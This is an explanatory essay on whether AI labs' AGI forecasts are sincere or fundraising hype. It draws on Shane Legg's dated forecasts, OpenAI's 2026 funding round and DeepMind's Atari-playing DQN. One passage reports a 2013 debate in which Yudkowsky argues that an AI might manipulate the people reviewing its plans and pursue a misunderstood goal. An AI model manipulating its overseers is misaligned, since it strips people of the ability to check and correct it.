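# Do frontier AI labs believe what they say about AGI, or is it hype for fundraising?

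## What the question asks and what would answer it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, say they expect to build one soon. The best known are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Training such models is very expensive, so the labs need investors, and those investors hear the forecasts. Critics and defenders of the labs have argued for years over whether the labs believe their forecasts or make them to raise money.

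Events at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, show how closely claims about AGI can coincide with fundraising. On 3 September 2026 the company released a model called GPT-6 Astra. In an interview recorded before the release and published the next day, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said "we're into the AGI era now", though he did not settle on whether the previous model, Astra or the next one marked its start. Less than two weeks later OpenAI was weighing a private funding round at about $1.5 trillion, roughly double its last private valuation. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*, reported that the company cited Astra and demand for its coding tool among its reasons for that price. By early November OpenAI had closed on $11 billion of a target of up to $30 billion, at a lower valuation of $1.25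 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026).

The dates fit Brockman's remark whether he was advertising the round or responding to the new model. By the account Dina relays, though, investors had opened the talks, and a company that has just finished its strongest model has reason to talk about AGI whether or not it needs cash.

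*Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reported on a dispute that predates Astra. Sam Altman of OpenAI had written that systems pointing towards AGI were coming into view, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that AGI could come as early as 2026. Many academics saw such claims as marketing. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher in Darmstadt, said the companies made them because they had made big investments that had to pay off.

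### What counts as AGI, a timeline and hype

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the same charter, OpenAI warned that it would need "to marshal substantial resources", so it has had both the goal of AGI and a need for money from early on.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, working memory and long-term memory storage, and measures them with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with zero for long-term memory storage.

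A system can meet one of these definitions without meeting another. A model that keeps written notes might do most paid work but fail a test of long-term memory; Brockman told Stratechery that he regards the way a system remembers as a detail. A model with the abilities of an educated adult might not outperform specialists at their own jobs. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser separates generality from level of ability, which people now conflate. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, whereas the early language models were general but barely articulate. In keeping with this distinction, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived when machines acquired language, years before Astra.

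AGI has sometimes been defined in terms of money. The Decoder, a news site, relayed a report that an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to returns of around $100 billion for early investors. Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that definitions of AGI mostly suit the finances of whoever offers them. They may be right, but that does not show that any given definition is a bad one. Aguilera Briones (2026) sensibly argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that a party that profits from a verdict is a poor judge of it, but that its criterion may still be sound. He also tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat an educated adult at many cognitive tasks, using six approaches to defining the term. Only the approach based on task performance alone supported the claim. He did the scoring himself, on evidence from 2024 and 2025,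 so the exercise illustrates that the answer depends on the definition but does not measure how much.

This matters for sincerity because a speaker can make AGI seem closer by using a less demanding definition. Someone who says "AGI is here" may be telling the truth by their own definition and still mislead an audience that has a more demanding one in mind. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reviewed the statements published after Astra's release, including Brockman's, and found that neither Brockman nor Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had specified a definition or a test.

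A timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or some stated level of AI ability, will arrive. Timelines come in forms that are easy to confuse. Someone who says AGI "could come as early as 2026" is giving the earliest date in a range, and could honestly say this while thinking the chance of AGI by then is one in ten. Shortening this to "AGI in 2026" in a headline wrongly presents the earliest date as the expected one.

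Hype means public claims stronger than the speaker's evidence warrants, which people make or repeat because the claims attract money, staff or attention.

### Four explanations for the same sentence

Suppose a founder tells investors that AGI will probably arrive by 2030. At least four states of mind could lie behind the sentence.

Suppose a founder tells investors that AGI will probably be built. The founder may privately think it very unlikely and say this to get the money, which is deliberate deceit. Or the founder may put the chance at 60% and sincerely report that belief, though the belief can still be wrong. The founder may also privately put the chance at 25% and round it up to "probably" because 25% would attract less interest. This last case falls between the other two, because the founder is exaggerating a sincere belief that most people would already find startling.

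The remaining possibility is motivated reasoning, in which a person sincerely comes to believe something partly because the belief benefits them. This founder also thinks 60% and says 60%, so an investor who asked for an honest opinion would get one. But the founder reached 60% by reading every promising result generously and treating every disappointing one as a temporary setback, in an office where the value of everyone's shares depended on the answer.

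Only the people in a company can hold any of these beliefs. Its researchers, its chief executive and whoever drafts its pitch to investors may each fit a different description, and the description that fits one person may change over ten years.

Much of the public argument confuses the effects of AGI talk with the beliefs of the people doing the talking. AGI talk functions as hype when it draws capital, staff and political attention. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) analyses these effects, describing how talk of AGI helps to mobilise resources and makes one future look unavoidable. Whether a lab's founder believes in AGI is a separate question. The same speech can be both sincere and hype, and a sincere speaker may well raise more money than a cynical one. Evidence that AGI talk raises money therefore does little to show that the speaker is lying.

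*AGI Hype*, a forum essay that treats AGI talk as a fundraising tool and a distraction for policymakers, grants that some in the industry may be honestly concerned. It argues that outsiders can analyse incentives but cannot produce evidence of intentions. But diaries, private messages and sacrifices are all evidence of intentions, even if none of them is proof. A commenter on the essay made a better point, which was that learning that AGI predictions work as hype had not changed the commenter's own estimate of how near AGI was.

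Whether the labs believe their forecasts is also a separate question from whether the forecasts are accurate, since an honest forecaster can be wrong by decades and someone who doesn't believe their own forecast can turn out to be right.

### Five tests

Five questions help to tell the explanations apart:

1. Did the belief come before the incentive?
2. Does private speech match public speech?
3. Did believers pay a cost for acting on the belief?
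4. Do people without the stake agree?
5. Do the claims move with the audience and with fundraising?

If someone recorded a belief before it could earn them anything, the earnings did not produce it. Alexander (2026) uses this argument in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* to defend the labs' warnings of danger, pointing out that Amodei was debating the risks of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In the 1990s, people even had a reason to keep such beliefs to themselves. Ben Goertzel, one of the first AGI researchers, told Musser that people who talked about building thinking machines were seen as nutcases. But a long-held belief that AGI will come one day does not show that a new claim that it will come in two years is sincere. Money is also only one incentive, since a person can enjoy being the prophet of a small circle long before there is any money to be made.

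Private speech is useful evidence because it isn't meant for investors. It works well for detecting deceit and fairly well for detecting exaggeration, but it doesn't help detect motivated reasoning, since people who have talked themselves into a belief will also express it in private. Some private speech is also still meant to persuade. An email to a co-founder, for example, may be an attempt to recruit or to win an argument over control. Outsiders usually see only the papers that survived and that a lawyer wanted a court to see.

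A costly signal is an act that demands too great a sacrifice from someone who does not hold the belief it expresses. Alexander gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. His refusal is evidence that he feared AI and distrusted the company, but only indirect evidence of when he expected AGI to arrive. Long hours at a lab are a weaker signal than they look, because an employee with shares also has a chance of a large payout.

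Some critics infer that labs are insincere when they don't act on their stated beliefs. rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, complains that lab leaders call for slower progress and then release stronger models, and concludes that the public should ignore what they say about risk. The mismatch is real and is some evidence of insincerity. But a chief executive who expects rivals to build AGI anyway can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone.

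Agreement from outsiders is better evidence that a claim is reasonable than that the speaker believes it. Outsiders' answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Barfield cites a survey by an association of AI researchers in which more than three quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Alexander cites another in which over half of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster from AI. Those results do not conflict, because a person can think AGI is distant, or beyond today's methods, and still think it is dangerous. It is also hard to find people with no stake at all, since sceptics have books, reputations and sometimes rival companies to protect.

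The last test is to compare what the same person tells investors, colleagues, legislators and a court, and to check whether their AGI timelines shorten when a funding round opens. A share prospectus, such as the one Anthropic filed in October 2026, is a valuable comparison because false statements in it carry legal liability. The timing of a forecast is weaker evidence, because labs tend to raise money when they have a new model to show, and a new model is also an honest reason to revise a forecast. The evidence from OpenAI's September has this weakness.

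### How much each kind of evidence should count

Bayes' rule puts a rough size on these differences. One starts with the odds that a speaker is sincere and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the speaker is sincere divided by the probability of seeing it if not:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if sincere) ÷ P(evidence if not sincere)

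The numbers below are illustrative; nobody has measured them. Each row applies one piece of evidence by itself, first to even odds and then to a sceptic's 20%.

| Evidence | If sincere | If not | Ratio | From 50% | From 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public claim that AGI is near | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 53% | 22% |
| Private diary entry to the same effect | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 86% | 60% |
| Giving up a fortune over the belief | 0.05 | 0.001 | 50 | 98% | 93% |

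The public claim is very weak evidence of belief, because a lab head who needs investors would make it whether or not they believed it. A diary entry moves a reader who starts at even odds to 86% confidence that the lab head is sincere, since people rarely lie in their diaries. Only one in twenty sincere people would give up a fortune, but they are fifty times as likely to do so as insincere people, and the strength of the evidence depends only on that ratio.

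A founder's failure to make a sacrifice is therefore very weak evidence of insincerity. On the same numbers, 95% of sincere people and 99.9% of insincere ones keep their money, so learning that a founder kept it lowers the probability of sincerity only from 50% to 49%. The diary result is more sensitive to its assumptions. If the writer expects others to read the entry one day, an insincere person becomes more likely to write it. If that probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the probability of sincerity drops from 86% to 60%.

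Multiplying all three ratios together would give a probability above 99%, but this assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the speaker is sincere. A diary entry and a resignation from the same week of the same quarrel are not independent. The table also counts as "sincere" a founder who reasoned from self-interest and ended up convinced, and no number of diaries would move that founder to the other column.

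### Selection effects

A selection effect is a pattern produced by who joins or stays in a group rather than by what the group learns. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI risk at Cambridge, suggested to Barfield that such an effect may explain the gulf between the labs and the universities, because people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join the companies that invest in them.

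A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. In a field of 1,000 researchers, 100 expect AGI within ten years. The labs recruit half of those 100 and 5% of the other 900, which gives them 50 believers and 45 doubters. About 53% of lab staff then expect AGI within ten years, compared with 10% of the whole field. This gap arises without anyone lying, fooling themselves, or having evidence that people outside the labs lack. If doubters are also quicker to leave, the share of believers rises further, even without new evidence.

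Investors also select for belief in AGI. If two founders are equally honest but one expects AGI in five years and the other in forty, a fund looking for enormous returns will favour the first, and ten years later the public hears mostly from the founder who got the money. This weakens the test of early belief. We should expect to find that today's lab heads believed in AGI when they were young, because early believers were the people most likely to start such labs. Old documents can show that they didn't invent the belief for investors, but those documents leave out everyone who was equally convinced of some other technology that never came.

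Lab employees can sincerely believe what they say about AGI because of selection, in which people who already believe it are more likely to work at a lab, or motivated reasoning, in which people who work there persuade themselves of it. In both cases, their confidence is poor evidence about when AGI will arrive. Lab staff do sometimes know things that outsiders do not, such as how an unreleased model performs. To tell whether their confidence reflects such knowledge or selection, an outsider needs to see the results or check a record of dated forecasts against what happened.

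## What future lab founders expected before there was money in it, 1999–2013

Shane Legg began recording dated forecasts before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and he reviewed them once a year on his personal blog. In December 2009, he was a researcher in theoretical neuroscience at University College London and had no investors. That month he explained when he expected "roughly human level AGI" and why, in a post titled *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009).

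### Legg's 2009 forecast

Legg expected the fastest supercomputers to keep improving exponentially, as they had for decades, although people had told him in 1990 and again in 2000 that this could not last another ten years. He predicted machines capable of about 10^18 calculations a second by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. A PC with two high-end graphics cards could already do about 10^13, and researchers had used weaker cards to train neural networks around 100 times faster than on ordinary processors. He concluded that a shortage of computing power was unlikely to prevent AGI, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms.

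Legg looked to the brain for the algorithms. Neuroscientists had evidence that the brain uses temporal difference learning, in which a learner keeps correcting its prediction of future reward as new information comes in. This is a kind of reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Many people had told Legg that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI. He thought that if the brain relied on it, a working AGI could too, and that each hint like this greatly reduced the number of designs worth trying.

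The cortex, the brain's outer layer, was a harder problem. Legg doubted that neuroscientists would be much help with it for at least five years. He guessed that within ten years machine-learning researchers would build networks good enough to do what the cortex does.

That guess is the weakest step in the argument. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), a study of past forecasts, criticised people who infer the date of AGI from growth in computer power without showing that no new ideas are needed. Legg did address the need for new ideas, but he based his estimate of when they would come on little except his own judgement.

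He thought AGI was most likely to arrive in 2025, which he said had been his prediction for the previous ten years. His mean estimate was 2028, because he gave some probability to the 2030s. He was 90% confident that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. He also predicted that sceptics would deny it when it happened.

Carl Shulman, commenting under the post, objected to the 90%. He argued that most people with similar ability and knowledge would not agree on such a narrow range, so Legg needed to explain why his conclusions differed from theirs. Legg replied that very few people followed both neuroscience and AGI, and that the ones he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted that this was "quite likely a selection bias". Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an expert in both AI and the study of the mind, who disagreed very strongly. Legg answered, "Let's hope that he's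 right", then explained why he thought Tenenbaum's field was unlikely to help much with AGI.

Shulman made the stronger argument. Legg had polled a handful of people who shared his interests and discounted the most qualified person who did not. But "let's hope that he's right" is an odd thing for someone trying to sell AGI to write. Legg sounds as if he expected AGI and was worried about it.

Legg also told a commenter that most AGI researchers he knew had almost no presence on the internet and left AGI out of their papers, "for fear of being labelled a crank". An academic who publicly predicted a date for AGI in 2009 was therefore taking a small risk with his career. One reader replied that his own estimate matched Legg's to the year, but the approval of a few blog readers is a much weaker incentive than a share in a company, so the post is good evidence that Legg believed what he wrote.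 We have only his word that he had held the view since about 1999, but he had little reason to invent it.

### The same forecast, sixteen years on

On 31 December 2011 Legg announced he was leaving the forecast unchanged. He now described it as a log-normal distribution with a mode (most likely year) of 2025 and a mean of 2028, assuming nothing like a nuclear war intervened. A log-normal distribution is a lopsided bell curve, here with a long tail towards later dates.

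People often summarise this forecast as "50% by 2028", but the 50% point of a distribution is its median, and 2028 was the mean. In a log-normal distribution the median follows from the other two:

median = (mode × mean × mean)^(1/3)

Counting from the forecast at the start of 2012, the mode was 13 years away and the mean 16, so the median was the cube root of 13 × 16 × 16, or 14.9 years. That puts the 50% point at about the start of 2027. The probability reached about 57% by the start of 2028, so "50% by 2028" slightly understates it.

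Legg did give those numbers himself in a 2011 email interview, where he put the chance of human-level AI existing at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. The 2050 date is hard to reconcile with the log-normal curve, which reaches 90% in about 2036. His median was steady, but he was much less sure how late human-level AI might arrive than the blog suggested, which supports Shulman's complaint.

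Fourteen years later, Legg was still giving forecasts for 2028. In an interview on 11 December 2025, Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50%. Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports that on 25 November 2026 he put the chance of it arriving before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional figure of 65%.

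His forecast has changed, although he seems to be repeating it. The 2011 curve gave about a 43% chance of AGI before December 2025. If AGI had not arrived by then, a forecaster who had learned nothing else should have moved their forecast later. The last column below shows that calculation, taking "by 2028" to mean by the start of 2028.

| Date | What Legg was forecasting | Chance before 2028, as he stated it | Chance before 2028 on the 2011 curve, if AGI had not yet arrived |
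|---|---|---|---|
| December 2011 | Human-level AGI | Not stated in the post | 57% |
| December 2025 | Minimal AGI | 50% | 26% |
| November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% | 15% |

If "by 2028" meant the end of that year, the 26% would rise to 37%, still well short of 50%. So Legg had become considerably more optimistic than his old forecast alone would justify. AI had improved enormously in the meantime, which is a good reason for optimism. The other possible reason is that minimal AGI is easier to build than what he had in mind in 2009.

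It is hard to tell, because Legg never defined "roughly human level". In the 2011 interview he called "human level" a rather vague term, since a machine would be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others. He was clearer in a later interview, summarised in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He defined minimal AGI as AI that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and full AGI as AI that covers the whole range of human cognition, including feats such as devising new scientific theories. He expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

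Minimal AGI is a fair reading of "roughly human level", and if that is what he meant, his forecast has barely changed. If he originally meant full AGI, the forecast has slipped to the early 2030s, which is later than his 2028 average but still within the range he gave in 2009. He has also set a high bar for claiming minimal AGI. He proposed that a system should first pass tests of all the typical human tasks, and that teams of people with full access to its workings should then fail to find a weak point after months of searching.

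Less than two weeks after Brockman's remark about "the AGI era" was published, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Legg thought it premature to declare AGI achieved. The institute, which Legg helps direct, launched with an essay that defined AGI more strictly, as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. According to the essay, present systems still failed at some basic tasks, but these gaps were likely to close soon. Restraint is easier for Legg than it would be for Brockman, because DeepMind belongs to Google and does not have to raise money from outside investors. But Legg was at least keeping to a standard he had set out before the question became so heated.

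Some of Legg's shorter-term forecasts can already be checked. He predicted that the fastest supercomputer of 2020 would perform 10^18 calculations a second. It managed a little under half of that, and the first to pass that mark on the standard test did so in 2022. In 2011 he also predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple new problems. By the end of 2019 researchers had rudimentary versions of those abilities, but mostly in separate systems. DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could chat, caption images, play games and control a robot arm, came fairly close in 2022. Both forecasts were a few years too early, which is respectable for predictions made about a decade ahead.

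### DeepMind's first investors

Legg founded DeepMind in London with Mustafa Suleyman and Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy who had designed video games. They meant to build AGI from the start, but in 2010 it was hard to raise money for that. An investor who asked a typical computer science professor about AGI would probably have heard that it was a waste of money.

Hassabis and Legg looked for an exception. That summer both spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference run by the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit concerned with superhuman AI. One of the institute's main donors was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an early investor in Facebook. Hassabis has since said that he approached Thiel at a party and, knowing that Thiel played chess, talked about the game instead of his company, and that this got him invited back to pitch. Thiel's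 venture fund became one of DeepMind's first backers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who was worried about the dangers of AI, also invested.

Someone with Hassabis's background could have raised money for a games company much more easily. He and Legg instead asked for money to build AGI, a term that put most investors off, which suggests that they wanted to build it. Thiel, however, had already given money to people who thought superhuman AI was coming, so the ambition was what attracted him. From 2010 onwards, Legg and Hassabis therefore had a financial reason to sound confident about AGI, at least to a few rich people.

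Legg gave 2025 and 2028 as his forecast dates in December 2009, when he had nothing to sell, and again in December 2011, when he had a company and investors. If the need for money had driven the forecast, one would expect the dates to move closer or the range to narrow. Instead, he kept the same dates and gave a later upper limit in the interview than before.

In the same interview, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen. Asked how likely human extinction would be soon after human-level AI if people built it badly, he said "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and that he didn't think anyone had a good estimate. He also feared that companies and governments might be in an arms race by the time mainstream researchers began to worry. Such talk would have alarmed an ordinary investor, though Tallinn would have found it responsible.

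The interviewer also asked Legg what milestone would make him think human-level AI was less than five years away. He said we would be getting close when a machine could learn to play a really wide range of games from what it saw, and apply what it had learned in one game to others. DeepMind worked on games before Google bought it in early 2014 and for years afterwards.

### Amodei and Altman before they ran labs

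Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford when he took part in a long discussion about AI on 27 October 2013. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, hosted it. Its best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, believed that a superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity unless its designers built in safety from the beginning. MIRI (2014) edited and paraphrased the transcript before publishing it, so the wording is not always Amodei's.

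Amodei thought AGI was worth arguing about through lunch, but he gave no date for it. The closest he came was an aside in the MIRI (2014) transcript, where he supposed that someone, probably Google, might build a system with visual perception similar to a human's "maybe within 10 or 20 years". Sight is only one part of general intelligence, so this was a much more modest forecast than Legg's.

Amodei was also less worried than Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine an AI that makes people happy by making them smile, and seems to work well until it is powerful enough to fill the world with artificial smiling faces. Amodei thought this was "a very strangely written AI". It would need a detailed understanding of what makes people happy to get them to smile at all, so it would be strange for its designers to have given it such a crude goal. More generally, he suggested that many AIs with the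 potential to end the world would also misunderstand the world, and would fail before they could do much damage. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference between smiles and happiness perfectly well, but its programmers would have misunderstood what it was pursuing.

Amodei and Yudkowsky also disagreed about oversight. Amodei expected that people could examine an AI's plans before acting on them and reject the bad ones. Yudkowsky expected that the plans would be too complicated to check, or that the AI would manipulate the people checking them. Amodei accepted that a highly capable AI could in principle have a worthless goal. He also said that the safety of AI "might deserve to be taken seriously or it might not" while objecting to Yudkowsky's claim to have a rare talent for it.

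This is the 2013 debate that Alexander cites in the labs' defence. His claim that the heads of AI companies were giving "the exact same warnings" before they had companies goes too far, because Amodei spent much of the conversation explaining why the danger might be smaller than Yudkowsky thought. If Amodei has since become more alarmed and come to think that AGI could be only a few years away, he did so during a period he has mostly spent working for AI companies. He may have changed his mind because he saw the technology improve up close, but we can't tell from the transcript, which records only his earlier views.

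There is less evidence of what Sam Altman expected, and it comes later. He published a blog post titled *AI* in February 2014, the month he became head of the start-up investor Y Combinator. In it he recommended artificial intelligence as a trend that people were probably ignoring. He wrote that it likely wouldn't work, like most new technologies, but that most people were far too pessimistic about its chances. A founder could hardly use that as a pitch, and it is closer to an investor's assessment of a good long shot.

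A year later, in *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought it would very likely arrive at some point, but that it was extremely hard to say when. He co-founded OpenAI that December. So he had written publicly about powerful AI before he had a lab to fund, but only shortly before, and he gave no timeline to compare with his later ones.

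### Were they unusual?

As far as anyone can tell from his blog, Legg's belief was sincere. But people have sincerely predicted human-level AI since the 1950s. To examine the record of such predictions, Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint where the forecaster had given a range.

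The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between them were common, but 34 of the 95 fell between 16 and 25 years after the forecast. Sceptics say researchers choose dates about twenty years away because that is near enough to make their work seem important and too far off for anyone to prove them wrong before they retire. The study found less support for another cynical theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 forecasters whose life expectancy could be estimated chose a date within five years of their expected death.

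Legg's 2009 forecast was in the popular range, since 2025 was 16 years away, but he changed the date little as it approached. He had chosen 2025 when it was about 25 years away, kept it when it was 14 years away, and was still giving 2028 when that was two years away. Someone who wanted AGI to be permanently twenty years off would have had to keep moving the date, whereas Legg let his get close enough that he risked embarrassment if he was wrong.

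Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. This became one of the paper's best-known conclusions, but it was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the paper's public data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each prediction was reached, and read "expert authority" as "expert". As a result, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and several others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016) agreed in a post of the same title, and attributed the error to a misunderstanding between him and Armstrong about what the data meant. The cluster of dates does not depend on that column, so the correction does not affect it.

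Armstrong then divided the forecasters again, this time by what they did for a living:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

He warned that the data were very sparse. Still, people who worked on AGI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years, and their answers were closer to futurists' than to their colleagues'. This gap already existed in 2012, so large investments in AGI can't explain it. The AGI researchers may have known something the others did not, but selection is a simpler explanation, since people who think AGI is centuries away rarely choose to work on it.

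DeepMind's founders came from this group. Their early forecasts are strong evidence against the theory that they made up their expectations for investors. They are much weaker evidence that the expectations were reasonable. The same database contains 15 predictions of human-level AI that had already failed, and the people who made them had expected it in a similar number of years.

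## How game-playing programs persuaded researchers, 2013–2019

In December 2013 DeepMind published a program that partly met Shane Legg's milestone for human-level AI, a machine that could learn a wide range of games and transfer what it learned between them. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) described how the program, called a deep Q-network (DQN), learned seven games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s games console, without being told the rules. DQN and its successors gave people who shared Legg's expectations demonstrations they could watch.

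### How DQN learned

In Breakout, one of the seven games, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and scores by breaking them. DQN received the screen image, changes in the score, a list of joystick actions and a signal when the game ended, and its program contained no description of a ball or a brick.

The program turned each picture grey and shrank it to 84 by 84 pixels. It then stacked the latest four pictures, since a single picture doesn't show which way the ball is moving. The stack went into a neural network, a program made of layers of simple units whose connections have adjustable strengths, or weights. The network produced one number for each available action (4 to 18, depending on the game). Each number, or Q-value, estimated the total future reward if the program took that action now and played as well as possible afterwards.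 The program usually took the action with the highest Q-value.

At the start these estimates are worthless, and nobody tells the program the right ones. DQN improved them with Q-learning, a method that researchers had known since around 1990. It relies on an equation that correct Q-values satisfy on average:

Q(s, a) = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here s is the current situation, a is the action, r is the reward that follows at once, and s′ is the next situation. The last term is the value of the best action, a′, available in that next situation. The discount γ is a number slightly below 1, which makes distant rewards count for less. In words, the value of an action is the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of the best action after it. While the program is still learning, the two sides of the equation disagree, and it adjusts its weights to shrink the squared difference:

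error = (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²

Suppose γ is 0.99 and the network gives moving left a value of 4.0. The program moves left and scores nothing, and the network gives the best action in the next situation a value of 5.0. The target is 0 + 0.99 × 5.0 = 4.95, so the program adjusts the weights to raise its estimate for moving left towards 4.95. The target is still mostly a guess, but it includes the actual score from one move. Over millions of steps, these updates raise the values of the moves that lead up to breaking a brick. This is a form of temporal difference learning, the method Legg had pointed to in 2009.

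A program that always chose the highest number would keep repeating whatever happened to work first. DQN therefore began by acting entirely at random and reduced the share of random actions to one in ten over the first million frames.

DQN also stored its million most recent frames, and after each move it learned from 32 past experiences drawn at random. Consecutive moments in a game are very alike, and a network that learns only from the latest ones can become unstable. If it starts moving mostly left, for instance, most of its new data comes from the left of the screen, and it learns little about the right. Drawing at random from a long memory reduces this problem and lets the program use each experience many times. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) reported in *From Pixels to Actions* that DQN did far worse without replaying stored experiences.

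They described replay as inspired by the hippocampus, a part of the brain that reactivates recent experiences during rest. Hassabis had been interested in the idea for years. According to *DeepMind and Google*, a long article about the company, he told the Singularity Summit in 2010 that the brain learns by replaying experiences during sleep and that AI researchers should emulate this. The link with neuroscience therefore doesn't seem to have been a later embellishment, although the 2013 paper had credited the technique to a 1993 report on robots.

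Earlier research gave specialists a particular reason to be impressed by DQN. In the 1990s a program called TD-Gammon had reached a superhuman level at backgammon by playing against itself, but similar attempts at chess, Go and checkers did less well, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case. Other researchers showed that combining Q-learning with a neural network could make the estimates grow without limit. Mnih and colleagues could not prove that DQN would avoid this, but it did not happen in any of their experiments.

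### Seven games, then 49

The table gives average scores from the 2013 paper. The last column uses a measure that DeepMind adopted in 2015, which sets random play at 0% and the human player at 100%.

| Game | Random play | DQN | Human expert | DQN relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
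| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

DQN beat the human expert at three games and every earlier learning program at six. Mnih and colleagues called its Beam Rider score "close to human performance", though it was only a little over half the human's. They said DQN did poorly at Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders because these games need strategies that extend over a long time. The human had practised each game for about two hours, whereas DQN trained on ten million frames, or at least 46 hours of play at the console's normal speed.

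In February 2015 DeepMind published results for 49 games in the journal *Nature*. Kumaran and Hassabis reported that DQN beat earlier programs at 43 of them and reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's level in more than half. In Breakout it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall, so that the ball bounced around behind the bricks and knocked them out.

A news report in *Nature* overstated the result. Gibney (2015), in *Game-playing software holds lessons for neuroscience*, wrote that DQN had become good enough to beat a professional in more than half the games, but that count included any game in which DQN reached at least 75% of the professional's level.

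DQN scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, one of the 49 games. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) puts DQN's training at 200 million frames, or more than five weeks of continuous play. The player earns no points until they cross a room full of hazards and reach a key. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) estimates that a program acting at random earns a reward about once in half a million steps. At that rate, a memory of a million experiences would contain about two rewards, and DQN sampled from its memory without favoring important experiences. Q-learning spreads the value of rewards back to earlier moves, so it can learn very little when rewards are this rare.

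### Why one program for many games looked general

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play only chess. Its engineers had built a lot of chess knowledge into it and would have had to start almost from scratch for another game. DeepMind's DQN used the same network design and learning method for every Atari game. In the 2013 experiments, the researchers changed only one setting, for Space Invaders. DQN normally received every fourth frame, but the game's blinking lasers were invisible at that rate, so the researchers gave it every third frame instead.

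Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, told Gibney that combining it with deep neural networks was "a big deal". Sutton was not a neutral judge, since he had supervised the doctorate of David Silver, one of DQN's designers, and he joined DeepMind in 2017. Nathan Sprague, a university researcher who had built his own version of DQN, had less connection to the company, and he found it surprising and impressive that one system could learn several games without adjustment between them.

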